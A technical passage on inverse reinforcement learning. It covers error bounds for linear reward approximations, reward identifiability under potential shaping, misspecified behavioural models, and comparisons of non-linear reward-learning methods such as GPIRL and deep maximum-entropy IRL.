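|V(π_E) − V(π)| ≤ |w·(μ_E − μ(π))| + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The learner controls the mismatch term and can estimate its largest possible size from data. Better matching doesn't reduce the residual term, and the learner can't estimate that term without the true reward.

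In the coat example, with a constant added as a feature, the best linear fit is 0.5 in every state, and its error is 0.5 everywhere. No linear fit can do better, because any linear function L of a and b satisfies L(00) + L(11) = L(10) + L(01). If all four errors were below 0.5, the left side would be less than 1 and the right side more than 1, so they could not be equal. With ε = 0.5 and no mismatch, the bound is 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10, which equals the gap between the expert and the 00-or-11 learner.

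The bound is therefore tight, since no smaller multiple of ε/(1 − γ) would be correct in every case. But 10 is also the largest gap possible between two policies when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so matching the two feature expectations guarantees nothing in this example.

Abbeel and Ng wrote that if the reward is not exactly linear, performance degrades gracefully, with a loss of order ε. This notation omits the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at the discount of 0.99 they used in their grid experiment. Syed and Schapire include the full term in their main theorem. They define the *representation error* as the smallest worst-case error that any permitted weight vector achieves. In the coat example, with both signs positive and no constant feature, the representation error is 1, so the theorem allows for a loss of 20. This exceeds the apparent gain of 5, and the theorem remains true even though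 the policy is as bad as possible.

### Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper

The same bound can show when a learner will do better than its demonstrator. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, use it this way in the paper that introduced D-REX, a method that creates its own ranked demonstrations by adding noise to a copied policy. Let the learned reward be w·φ(s), with absolute weights that sum to at most 1, and let e(s) be the true reward minus the learned one. Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the learned policy π̂ has a higher true return than the demonstrations if

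V(π*) − V(D) > ‖μ(π*) − μ(π̂)‖∞ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

- V(π*) − V(D) is the room for improvement. It compares the true return of the best possible policy, π*, with the average true return of the demonstrations. For an optimal demonstrator it is zero, and the condition can't hold.
- ‖μ(π*) − μ(π̂)‖∞ is the largest difference in any single feature expectation between the learned policy and the best one. The comparison is with π* and not with the demonstrator, so copying a poor demonstrator closely does not make this term small.
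- 2ε/(1 − γ) is the residual term, where ε is now the largest error of the *learned* reward in any state.

The right side is an upper limit on the learned policy's regret, by the derivation above with π* in place of the expert. If the demonstrator's regret is larger than that limit, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator. Suppose γ = 0.9, the best policy earns 10, the demonstrations average 6, and the feature difference is 1. The condition requires 20ε < 3, so the learned reward must be accurate to within 0.15 in every state.

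Nobody can check the condition in a real task, because all three terms depend on the true reward. Brown and colleagues use the condition to argue for improving the learned reward. They say that with a perfect reward, reinforcement learning can make the feature difference small.

The feature difference is unnecessary if π̂ is exactly optimal for the learned reward. Then π* can't have a higher expected return than π̂ under that reward, so w·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) is at most zero, and the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This simpler bound holds for any learned reward, linear or not. The original theorem already allows the features to be the activations of a deep network. A richer reward class may allow a smaller ε, but whether the learner achieves it depends on the data.

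### When the bound is too loose to use

The residual term describes an extreme case in which the expert spends all its time where the linear reward is most underestimated and the learner spends all its time where it is most overestimated. Real policies seldom differ so neatly. If d_π(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under policy π, the exact contribution of the residual is

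Σ_s (d_{π_E}(s) − d_π(s)) · e(s).

A large error therefore matters only in states that the two policies visit at different rates. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the residual is 0.5 in one state and zero everywhere else. If neither policy spends more than 1% of its discounted time in that state, the residual changes the gap by at most 0.05, compared with the 10 given by the bound.

The bound is also loose when the errors all have the same sign. If e(s) lies between 0 and 0.5, subtracting 0.25 from it changes every policy's return by the same amount and halves ε. The proof of Theorem 1 first derives a tighter bound, with the largest error minus the smallest in place of 2ε, and then simplifies it.

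The bound is even looser for tasks with rare rewards. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.99. No policy can have a return above 1, but the bound already equals 1 when ε = 0.005. So even when a linear reward is accurate to within half a percent of the goal reward in every state, the bound is too loose to distinguish a perfect policy from a useless one. This looseness is consistent with Vroman's observation that the best linear fit to a non-linear reward often produces the right behaviour anyway.

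The mismatch term has a similar weakness. Brown and Niekum tighten it by noting that, when the absolute weights sum to 1, the worst weight vector puts all the weight on the feature with the largest mismatch. They still consider the result overly pessimistic, because that weight vector may be very unlikely given the demonstrations. Instead, they sample weight vectors in proportion to how well each explains the demonstrations, calculate the policy's regret under each one, and report a high quantile of the regrets, such as the 95th percentile.

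This gives much tighter bounds when the reward is linear, but it has no residual term, so the bounds can be too low when the reward is not linear. In the coat example, the best policy under weights w_a and w_b turns on each feature that has a positive weight. The 00-or-11 learner has each feature on half the time, so its regret is 5|w_a| + 5|w_b|, which is 5 for every weight vector in the sample. The method would therefore give a bound of 5 with no apparent uncertainty, although the learner's true regret is 10. It would give the same bound for the expert, whose true regret is zero.

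## Whether behaviour determines the reward

A network that can represent the true reward could reduce the residual to zero. But the learner still has to find that reward among the others in the class that fit the same behaviour, and a larger class contains more of them. Sometimes even unlimited demonstrations can't distinguish between them.

### Potential shaping

Suppose the walker's reward can depend on her action as well as her state. We subtract 9 from her reward for setting off towards the canal, and raise the reward on the canal from 1 to 11. Heading for the canal was worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and is now worth −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9. Her choices stay the same, so the observer can't tell whether she mildly likes the canal or loves it but hates setting off for it.

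This is an example of *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and define a new reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. In the example, Φ is 10 on the canal and 0 everywhere else. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, because each step subtracts what the next step adds back, and only Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy therefore gains the same amount on average, and their order stays the same.

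Shaping doesn't change a noisy demonstrator's choices either. Kang shows that it adds Φ(s) to the value of every action available in s. This multiplies every exp(Q(s, a)) by the same factor, which cancels in the choice probabilities.

A *maximum-entropy expert* follows the noisy choice formula at every step and allows for noise in its later choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in one known environment, two rewards give such an expert the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

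The reason is short. With β = 1, the log of the choice probability is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state, including the bonus for varied choices. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Unlimited demonstrations determine log π(a | s) but not V. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that any function of the state can replace V, within mild technical limits.

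Setting V to zero gives the reward log π(a | s), which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls myopic. For the walker, this reward is −0.48 for heading to the park, −1.11 for the canal, −2.91 for the road, and 0 for everything else. It reproduces her behaviour exactly, but it only records how likely she is to make each choice. If the park closes and everyone who heads for it ends up on the road, a planner with this reward still heads for the park.

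In the original environment, every shaped reward puts the policies in the right order, so the ambiguity does no harm there. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows how bad it can get when the environment changes. He measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that using one in place of the other causes little regret. If the transitions or the discount factor change, then for every true reward there is another that fits the same demonstrations and is almost as far away as the scale allows. (For changed transitions, this assumes that the reward may also depend on the next state.)

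### A larger class does not settle it

Suppose the observer watches the noisy walker forever and learns exactly how often she takes each route. Those three frequencies sum to 1, so they amount to two independent numbers. Let greenery be 2 in the park, 1 on the canal and 0 elsewhere, and let noise be 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere. Her true reward is greenery minus noise, so it belongs to all three of these classes:

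| Reward class | Unknown numbers | Numbers her choices leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of greenery and noise | 2 | 0 |
| Any function of the state | 5 | 3 |
| Any function of the state and action | 7 | 5 |

If the reward can be any function of the state, her choices determine the differences in reward between the three routes, but not the rewards of the office and home or a constant added to all three routes. If the reward can also depend on the action, her choices don't determine even these differences, because a penalty for setting off can offset any reward on arrival. This leaves one number per state undetermined, as the theorem implies.

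If two rewards in a small class fit the data equally well, both are also in any larger class that contains it, so enlarging the class never helps to choose between them. A larger class is useful only when the smaller one does not contain the true reward.

A trained network returns a single reward, and Skalse considers whether its preference for simple functions could select the right one. That preference can't guarantee the right choice, because if two different rewards would produce the same demonstrations, a fixed selection rule returns the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one. Choosing a compromise between the candidates can at best halve the worst-case error. Belomestny and colleagues use least squares to select one reward, and they describe this as choosing a representative of the rewards that fit.

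### Normalisation and new environments

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one *anchor action* in each state, often at zero. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the modeller supplies its cost. Write a_s for the anchor action in state s. If its reward is zero, the formula for r becomes

V(s) = −log π(a_s | s) + γE[V(s′)],

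where s′ now follows the anchor action. This equation has exactly one solution V, and V then gives the reward of every other action.

Kang points out that an anchor does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. But the recovered rewards are the true ones only if the anchor rewards are. Suppose an economist assigns a reward of zero to heading for the road and to the only available action in each of the other states. The recovered rewards are then 2.43 for heading to the park, 1.8 for heading to the canal and zero for being in either place, so they again describe only habits.

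Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. A change to only part of the environment may not be enough. Suppose the observer also watches the walker during a month when the park gate is shut half the time. This rules out a hidden bonus of 10 in the park with an offsetting penalty for setting off, because the penalty would have to be 8.1 in the first month and 4.5 in the second. It doesn't rule out the penalty of 9 for the canal, because nothing about the canal has changed.

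*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition under which two experts fail to determine the reward, which is that shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "value-distinguishing" for the assumption under which two experts determine the reward up to a constant. Changing the discount factor would reveal the canal charge. At γ = 0.5, heading for the canal would be worth −9 + 0.5 × 11 = −3.5 with the charge and 0.5 without it.

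Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an observer could learn by designing the environments. They assume a perfect optimiser with an unknown reward between −1 and 1 in each state, and they fix one reference state at zero. Their procedure is a binary search:

1. In every other state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there.
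2. The experimenter adds a known bonus to each state.
3. Staying shows that the unknown reward plus the bonus is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero.
4. The experimenter changes the bonuses to halve each remaining interval, and repeats.

After ten tasks, the interval for every state is about 0.002 wide, however many states there are. The only other ambiguity is the constant that the reference state fixed, which Amin and colleagues prove does not affect the optimal policy in any task. The method is difficult to apply to a person, who would have to act in ten invented worlds.

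If the experimenter can't choose the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward, because the same task could simply repeat. Amin and colleagues instead limit how often the learner acts noticeably worse than the person would. The number of such mistakes is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), where ε is the tolerated loss and d is the number of states, or the number of features if the reward is linear. Linearity can therefore make learning much cheaper here. (Ranked demonstrations reduce the ambiguity in another way, by comparing behaviour that an expert might never show.)

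### When the reward really is linear

Assuming a linear reward excludes most shaped alternatives, because a shaped reward is usually not a weighted sum of the chosen features. The canal charge, for example, would need a feature for setting off towards the canal, which neither greenery nor noise can replace.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test for whether any ambiguity remains, based on the shape of the convex objective that maximum-entropy learning minimises over the possible weights w. If the objective curves upwards in every direction, it has a single lowest point. If it is flat in some direction, moving the weights that way leaves the fit unchanged.

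Their curvature condition requires the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix of second derivatives to be above zero. They prove that a direction is flat exactly when changing the weights in that direction amounts to potential shaping, apart from changes in places the expert never reaches. The curvature in a direction v measures how much the available actions differ in their long-run total of v·φ. If the actions don't differ, changing the weights in that direction can't affect any choice.

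Greenery and noise satisfy the condition in the walk home. A third feature that is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere would violate it. Every route gets her home at the same time, so the weight on this feature could be anything. The flat directions don't depend on w or the demonstrations, so a designer who knows the environment can look for them before recording any demonstrations.

When the condition holds, the squared error in the weights and the excess mismatch between the learned and observed behaviour both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for the excess mismatch shrank as 1/√n, so ten times as much data reduced them only by a factor of about three. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when transitions are deterministic and the true reward is linear, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

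One reason for caution is that the error measure gives less importance to directions with little curvature. A weight that barely affects behaviour in the original environment may be badly wrong even when the measured error is small, and it could matter a great deal in a new environment.

Second, when the true reward is not linear, the guarantee still holds and the learner converges quickly to the best-fitting weights, but the mismatch with the expert's behaviour includes a term that more data can't reduce. In the coat and heating example, the objective curves in every direction and has its only minimum at zero weights, so the weights are identifiable but give the wrong reward.

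### When the feasible set collapses

If an expert never makes mistakes, wrongly assuming that the reward is linear can leave no useful reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this in *linear Markov decision processes*, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features φ(s, a).

Their Proposition 3.1 concerns two sets of feature vectors at each time step, one for the actions the expert takes in all the states it visits and one for the actions it rejects there. A *separating hyperplane* is a flat boundary with one set on each side. By the proposition, if no time step has such a boundary, the feasible set contains only the zero reward.

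The proof relies on optimal action values also being linear in these processes, so Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) at each time step. The same w must give the expert's action the highest value in every visited state. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that w must separate the two sets. If no w can, w is zero at every time step, and so is the reward.

Their example has two states and one decision. The expert chooses action a₁ in both states. In the first state, the single feature is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the weight must be at least zero. In the second state, the values are reversed, so the weight must also be at most zero, and is therefore zero.

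However, the proposition is too strong as stated. An action is optimal relative to the other actions in the same state, but the two sets combine features from different states. Suppose the expert's action has a feature value of 1 in one state, where the alternative has 0, and 3 in another, where the alternative has 2. The sets are {1, 3} and {0, 2}, and no threshold separates them. Yet a weight of 1 makes the expert's action best in both states.

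The proof idea still works if we use differences instead. For each visited state and rejected action, we subtract the rejected action's features from those of the expert's action. A weight vector fits exactly when its dot product with every difference is at least zero. In the counterexample, the differences are 1 and 1, so any positive weight fits. In the two-state example, they are 1 and −1, so only zero fits. In the coat and heating example, they point in all four directions along the axes, so only the zero vector fits.

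One unusual choice can cause the collapse. Lazzati and colleagues consider an expert who takes a₁ in every state, where the feature is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. Every non-negative weight fits this behaviour, but if the expert takes a₂ in just one state, only zero fits. To estimate the feasible set reliably, a learner therefore has to check practically every state, so the number of samples it needs grows with the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues propose instead grading each reward by how far the expert's return falls short of the optimal return under that reward.

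A model with a noisy expert is also less sensitive to exceptions. If the expert takes a₁ in 999 of 1,000 equally common states, the best-fitting weight at β = 1 is log 999, or about 6.9, so the one exception makes the estimated preference for a₁ finite but doesn't remove it.

### A true reward outside the class

The usual objection to linear rewards goes roughly as follows:

1. The true reward is not a weighted sum of the features.
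2. The learner can return only weighted sums.
3. Therefore, the learner can't return the true reward.
4. Therefore, it fails to recover what the demonstrator wants.

The first premise is plausible when there are few features, the second is true by definition, and the third step follows. But the fourth step assumes that only the exact true reward is acceptable. A network would usually fail that standard too, because behaviour in one environment doesn't distinguish the true reward from its shaped versions.

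A linear reward may also be one of those shaped versions. Suppose the walker actually has the canal charge of 9 and the canal reward of 11. Greenery minus noise is then the wrong reward, but it produces the same choices and the same order of policies in her present environment. So the natural reply to the objection is that a linear reward can be wrong and still produce the right choices.

This reply often fails once choices involve more than one step. Suppose the true reward is x², where x is never negative, and the learner uses the linear reward x. For any single choice between certain outcomes, the two rewards agree, because the larger x also has the larger square. No number of such choices by a perfect optimiser would reveal the difference. Now consider two plans with two steps each, without discounting:

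| Plan | Total under x² | Total under x |
|---|---|---|
| Visit 0, then 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Visit 2, then 2 | 8 | 4 |

The true reward favours the first plan and the linear reward favours the second. With discounting, the disagreement remains for any γ above 0.8. Squaring preserves the order of individual rewards but not the order of their sums. It doesn't preserve the order of averages either, so the two rewards can disagree over a single step if the outcome is uncertain. For example, an even chance of 0 or 3 averages 4.5 under x² and 1.5 under x, while a certain 2 gives 4 and 2.

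Noisy choices can also distinguish the two rewards. At β = 1, the demonstrator would choose 1 over 0 about 73% of the time under either reward. They would choose 3 over 2 about 73% of the time under the linear reward, but about 99% of the time under the true reward.

Showing the linear learner the two-step choice rules out every weight except zero instead of correcting its reward. If a demonstrator prefers 3 to 2 in a single step, the weight w on x must be at least zero. If the same person prefers "0, then 3" to "2, then 2", we also need 3w ≥ 4w, so w must be at most zero. The learner therefore loses the reward that got every single-step choice right, and only w = 0 remains feasible.

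A richer class that can represent x² avoids this collapse, but it doesn't determine the reward. Every reward xᵖ with p above about 1.71, including x² and x³, fits both observations. Additional choices narrow the range of p. If the demonstrator also prefers 3 followed by 3 over 0 followed by 4, p must be below about 2.41, which excludes x³.

The objection is therefore right about recovering the reward itself, and often about how policies rank, but it doesn't establish that the learned policy will be bad. In the two-step example, the linear learner earns 8, while the best plan earns 9.

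### A wrong model of the demonstrator

A learner can also fail because it has the wrong *behavioural model*, the rule that connects the demonstrator's reward to their choices. In a thesis that builds on several papers with Abate, Skalse argues that every practical behavioural model is somewhat wrong. The question is how much error a learner can tolerate.

If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, behaviour determines very little about the reward in the worst case. Skalse proves that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, it is impossible to guarantee an error in the inferred reward below 0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1. The result holds for perfect optimisers as well as the usual noisy ones, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

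Shaping explains why such a small mistake can matter. Suppose the walker receives a penalty of 900 for setting off towards the canal and a reward of 1,001 once she is there. At γ = 0.9, heading for the canal is worth 0.9, the same as before. At γ = 0.89, it is worth −9.11, so she avoids it. Lowering γ by 0.01 reduces the discounted reward by about 10, which is enough to leave it smaller than the penalty.

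The proof relies on pairs of rewards that differ by shaping. A linear class that satisfies the curvature condition contains no such pairs, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. This may be an advantage of a restricted class, but only if the class includes the true reward.

A wrong behavioural model can also look just like a wrong reward class. Suppose someone's true reward is x, but they like risk and judge each plan by the average square of its total. They prefer an even chance of 0 or 3 to a certain 2, as would someone with a reward of x² who maximises average return. If the learner assumes the person maximises the average return, no positive weight on x fits this choice. An observer might blame linearity and switch to a network, which could fit the choice by learning x².

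The network's reward would be wrong even though the network can represent the true one. It predicts that the person will choose 0 then 3 over 2 then 2, because it scores the first plan 9 and the second 8. But this person squares the total, which gives 9 for the first plan and 16 for the second, so they choose 2 then 2. The true reward is linear, and the network fit the behaviour better because it absorbed the person's attitude to risk into the reward.

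## Learning non-linear rewards from demonstrations

The earliest non-linear methods kept the weighted sum and let the learner add features during training. They extended *maximum margin planning* (MMP), which learns a linear cost (a negative reward) from example paths. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), MMP looks for a cost function that gives the demonstrated path a lower cost than every alternative, by a margin that is wider for worse alternatives.

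### Adding features during training

Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues introduced MMPBoost in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights on the current features. Then lower the cost of every state off the demonstrated path, which enforces the margin, and plan the cheapest path.
2. Label the states on the planned path +1 and the states on the demonstrated path −1.
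3. Train a classifier or a small regression tree to predict these labels from the original features.
4. Add its output to every map as a new feature.

The new feature is therefore a non-linear function of the old ones that separates the learner's mistakes from the person's choices.

In one test, a person drew paths on aerial photographs, and the learner received only the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best linear cost was nearly the same everywhere, so the planner took straight lines. MMPBoost imitated the person well on a new area, and the first feature it added mostly detected roads. This test favours MMPBoost, because blurred copies of one image are a poor basis for a weighted sum. But MMPBoost also beat linear MMP when the latter had extra features that people had engineered for these photographs.

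Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell's *Learning to Search* develops the idea further in a family of methods named LEARCH. Each round adds a learned function to the logarithm of the cost, which keeps the cost positive, as many path planners require. In the simplest version the cost is exp(w·φ), with the same features as linear MMP. The exponential doesn't change which of two cells has the lower cost, but it can change which of two paths has the lower total. Suppose a robot can cross one cell with w·φ = 5 or go around it through three cells with w·φ = 2. Crossing has the lower total under a linear cost (5 against 6), but the detour has the lower total under the exponential cost (about 22 against 148).

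This is the same effect as with the rewards x and x², and here it made a practical difference. On held-out photographs, the exponential version followed the person's paths where linear MMP again took nearly direct routes. It also had a lower validation loss with richer features for colour and texture. Ratliff and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of costs that the exponential allows. Since feature matching does not apply to a non-linear reward, they instead measure how far the planned path departs from the demonstration.

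FIRL takes a different approach. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) introduced it in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner first finds rewards that fit the demonstrations, then fits a regression tree to those rewards. Each branch of the tree is a logical conjunction of simple features, such as "police car nearby and speed above 2", and Levine and colleagues use these conjunctions as the new features. In a driving simulator, they compared it with earlier methods on a "lawful" driving style:

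| Method | Mispredictions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| MMP (linear) | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng (linear) | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

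Standard MMPBoost did no better than linear MMP, even though its reward class is larger. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features in the simulator, which MMPBoost has no way to discard. It did better when they started it from a single feature they knew was relevant, though the car still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. In this test, selecting relevant features mattered at least as much as combining features non-linearly.

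### Similar states, similar rewards

Levine, Popović and Koltun proposed a smoother alternative, GPIRL, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). The learner assigns rewards to a set of reference states and interpolates between them. A *kernel* measures how similar two states with features x and x′ are:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ Λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

States with high similarity get similar rewards. Λᵢ controls how much feature i matters, so a feature with Λᵢ near zero has almost no effect. The learner chooses the reference rewards, β and the Λᵢ together to maximise the probability of the demonstrations plus a term that favours simple rewards. It assumes the same noisy expert as maximum-entropy learning.

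If β and the Λᵢ were fixed, the reward would be linear: in every state it would be a weighted sum of known functions, with the reference rewards as weights. Learning the Λᵢ changes those functions, and Levine and colleagues note that the problem is then generally not convex. They restart the search from several random points to avoid poor solutions. The method also becomes slow with many reference states, because each step inverts a matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of reference states.

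### Passing the visit difference through a network

According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), many methods still rely on the maximum-entropy principle. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) showed how to use this principle to train a neural network as the reward function. The gradient takes three short steps to derive.

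Let n_s be the number of times a path visits state s. With deterministic transitions, the probability of a path is exp(Σ_s n_s r(s))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is therefore

L = Σ_s d_E(s) r(s) − log Z,

where d_E(s) is the expert's average number of visits to s. To see how L changes with the reward of one state, we differentiate log Z:

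∂ log Z/∂r(s) = (1/Z) Σ_paths n_s exp(Σ_s′ n_s′ r(s′)) = Σ_paths P(path) n_s.

This is the number of visits to s that the current reward predicts, d_r(s). So ∂L/∂r(s) = d_E(s) − d_r(s), and the reward should rise wherever the expert goes more often than the learner. If a network with weights θ computes the reward, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (d_E(s) − d_r(s)) · ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ.

Backpropagation computes this sum by treating the difference in visits to each state as the error in the network's output for that state. For a linear reward, ∂r/∂w is φ(s), and the sum reduces to the difference in feature expectations used in linear maximum-entropy learning.

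In the coat and heating example, a network can keep learning where a linear learner stops. Suppose the expert visits the states 10 and 01 five times each, and an untrained learner visits all four states 2.5 times each. The differences in visits, expert minus learner, are −2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −2.5 for 00, 10, 01 and 11. The gradient for a linear weight on the coat is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, and the same holds for the heating, so a linear learner stops. A network with the two hidden units from before, h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), has a gradient of −2.5 for the output weight on h₂, because h₂ is 1 in the state 11 and 0 elsewhere. Training lowers that weight, which makes 11 less attractive. The gradient for the weight on h₁ starts at zero but then becomes positive, and the network moves towards the correct reward.

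As in the linear version, each update requires the learner to solve the forward problem for the current reward and calculate the resulting visits. The main disadvantage of the non-linear version is that the optimization problem is no longer convex.

### Why the objective is no longer convex

The quantity to minimise, −L, is convex in the list of rewards r(s), but in a network these rewards depend on the weights non-linearly.

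The training objective is not convex in the network's weights. Suppose the learner has unlimited demonstrations from a noisy expert whose reward is 1 in the states 10 and 01 and 0 in the other two. The network h₁ − 2h₂ fits perfectly, and so does the same network with its hidden units swapped. If the objective were convex, the average of these two sets of weights would fit perfectly too. But averaging makes both units max(0, a + b − 0.5), each with an output weight of −0.5. The resulting reward is 0 in the state 00, −0.5 in 10 and 01, and −1.5 in 11, so it ranks the state with neither coat nor heating highest.

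Training can therefore end in different places depending on where it starts, and a zero gradient no longer proves that the fit is the best possible. But when the gradient is zero, the learner still matches the expert's expectations of the learned features h_θ(s), because the gradient for the last layer's weights is the visit difference multiplied by those features. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then covers any true reward that is linear in them. If training has driven every hidden unit to zero in every state, the match is trivial and the guarantee covers only constant rewards.

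### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues designed Objectworld, the best-known test for comparing linear and non-linear rewards. It is a 32 by 32 grid in which objects, each with an inner and an outer colour, lie on random cells. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. No other colours affect the reward. The learner's features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour, or yes-or-no versions such as "less than four cells away".

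Let A be 1 near colour 1 and B be 1 near colour 2, by these thresholds, with each 0 otherwise. If we scale the rewards to 1 and −1, the true reward is

R = −A + 2AB.

With yes-or-no features, a linear learner has A and B but not their product. By the same argument as in the coat and heating example, any weighted sum must be wrong by at least 0.5 in some state. The sum B − 0.5 is wrong by exactly 0.5 in every state, and it sends the agent to colour 2 whether or not colour 1 is nearby. If the features are plain distances, the linear learner also lacks the thresholds.

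The demonstrations were 8-step paths from a noisy expert. Both GPIRL and linear maximum-entropy learning assume this kind of expert, so neither had the better model of it. Levine and colleagues measured regret in the training grid and in four new grids with different object positions, and repeated each test eight times. With 16 or more paths, GPIRL's rewards performed as well as the true reward, even in the new grids. The linear learner improved with more data but was consistently worse than GPIRL, especially when the features were plain distances. A version that favoured sparse weights did better than the standard linear learner but still worse than GPIRL.

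A second test, in a highway simulator, shows why testing in new environments matters. The expert drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police vehicles, so the reward for speed depended on whether police were nearby. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than earlier methods on the training road but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had learned a reward that produced good behaviour on the training road without capturing why the expert drove that way.

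Wulfmeier and colleagues repeated the Objectworld comparison using a network with two hidden layers. The network needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to match its performance, while the linear learner couldn't capture the reward well. When there were more distracting colours, the network overfitted slightly more than GPIRL.

They also built a harder test, Binaryworld, where every cell is red or blue. The features are the colours of the nine cells in a state's 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Here the network clearly beat GPIRL. Turning a fifth cell blue changes the reward from positive to negative, yet the two neighbourhoods differ in only one feature, so GPIRL's kernel treats them as similar. A method that combined features by logical conjunction also did poorly. It would need 512 conjunctions, one for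 each possible neighbourhood. A designer who knew that the number of blue cells mattered could have supplied two features, "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", which would have let a linear learner represent the reward exactly.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also replaced the designed features with a map of the objects or colours. The network learned spatial features from this map using layers that combine information from neighbouring cells. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the network with designed features.

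Researchers still use Objectworld, more than ten years after these comparisons. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues reran it in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with 50 objects and 16 repeats per condition. They compared the linear and network learners with learners whose rewards decrease with the squared distance between a state's features and a learned ideal point. With ordinary distance, this is the set-point reward from the temperature example. In hyperbolic space, which is curved, the reward also includes interactions between features. The hyperbolic rewards had the lowest regret in both the training and the new grids, although they have only one parameter per feature, like a linear reward. So the gain from a non-linear reward doesn't have to come from more parameters.

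Rusu and colleagues then applied the same methods to the walks of museum visitors, with 18 walks for training and 4 for testing. The best hyperbolic reward had 15 parameters and predicted the walks better than a network with 1,601. When they varied the distances to two exhibits together, the network's reward was close to a sum of two separate effects, so it hadn't learned an interaction, although it could have represented one. Four test walks are too few for a firm ranking, but the result illustrates that a large class of reward functions helps little when data are scarce.

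### Tests where the true reward is linear or unknown

Levine and colleagues say they chose their experiments to be hard for linear rewards. When the designer already has features that make the true reward linear, they expect maximum-entropy learning to do about as well as GPIRL, but they don't test this. Vroman's results on small grids suggest that a linear reward can even do better in new environments.

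For real behaviour nobody knows the true reward, but a comparison can still vary the reward class and hold the learning algorithm fixed. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) do this in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They learned from the recorded trips of people using navigation and counted how often the best route under the learned reward matched the driver's route exactly. One reward is a weighted sum of road properties such as travel time, distance and road type. Another is a network. A third is a *sparse linear* reward, which has so many weights that it can correct the reward of a single road segment. In a set of test cities, the share of exact matches for car trips was:

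| Algorithm | Linear | Network | Sparse linear | Network + sparse linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMP/LEARCH | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Barnes and colleagues' own | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

Replacing the weighted sum with a network added at most about one percentage point, while using more detailed features and keeping the reward linear added about four to six. In one case, a map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody closes. The sparse reward corrected this by learning a large bonus for that segment. A network that receives only a road's general properties can't correct one segment alone.

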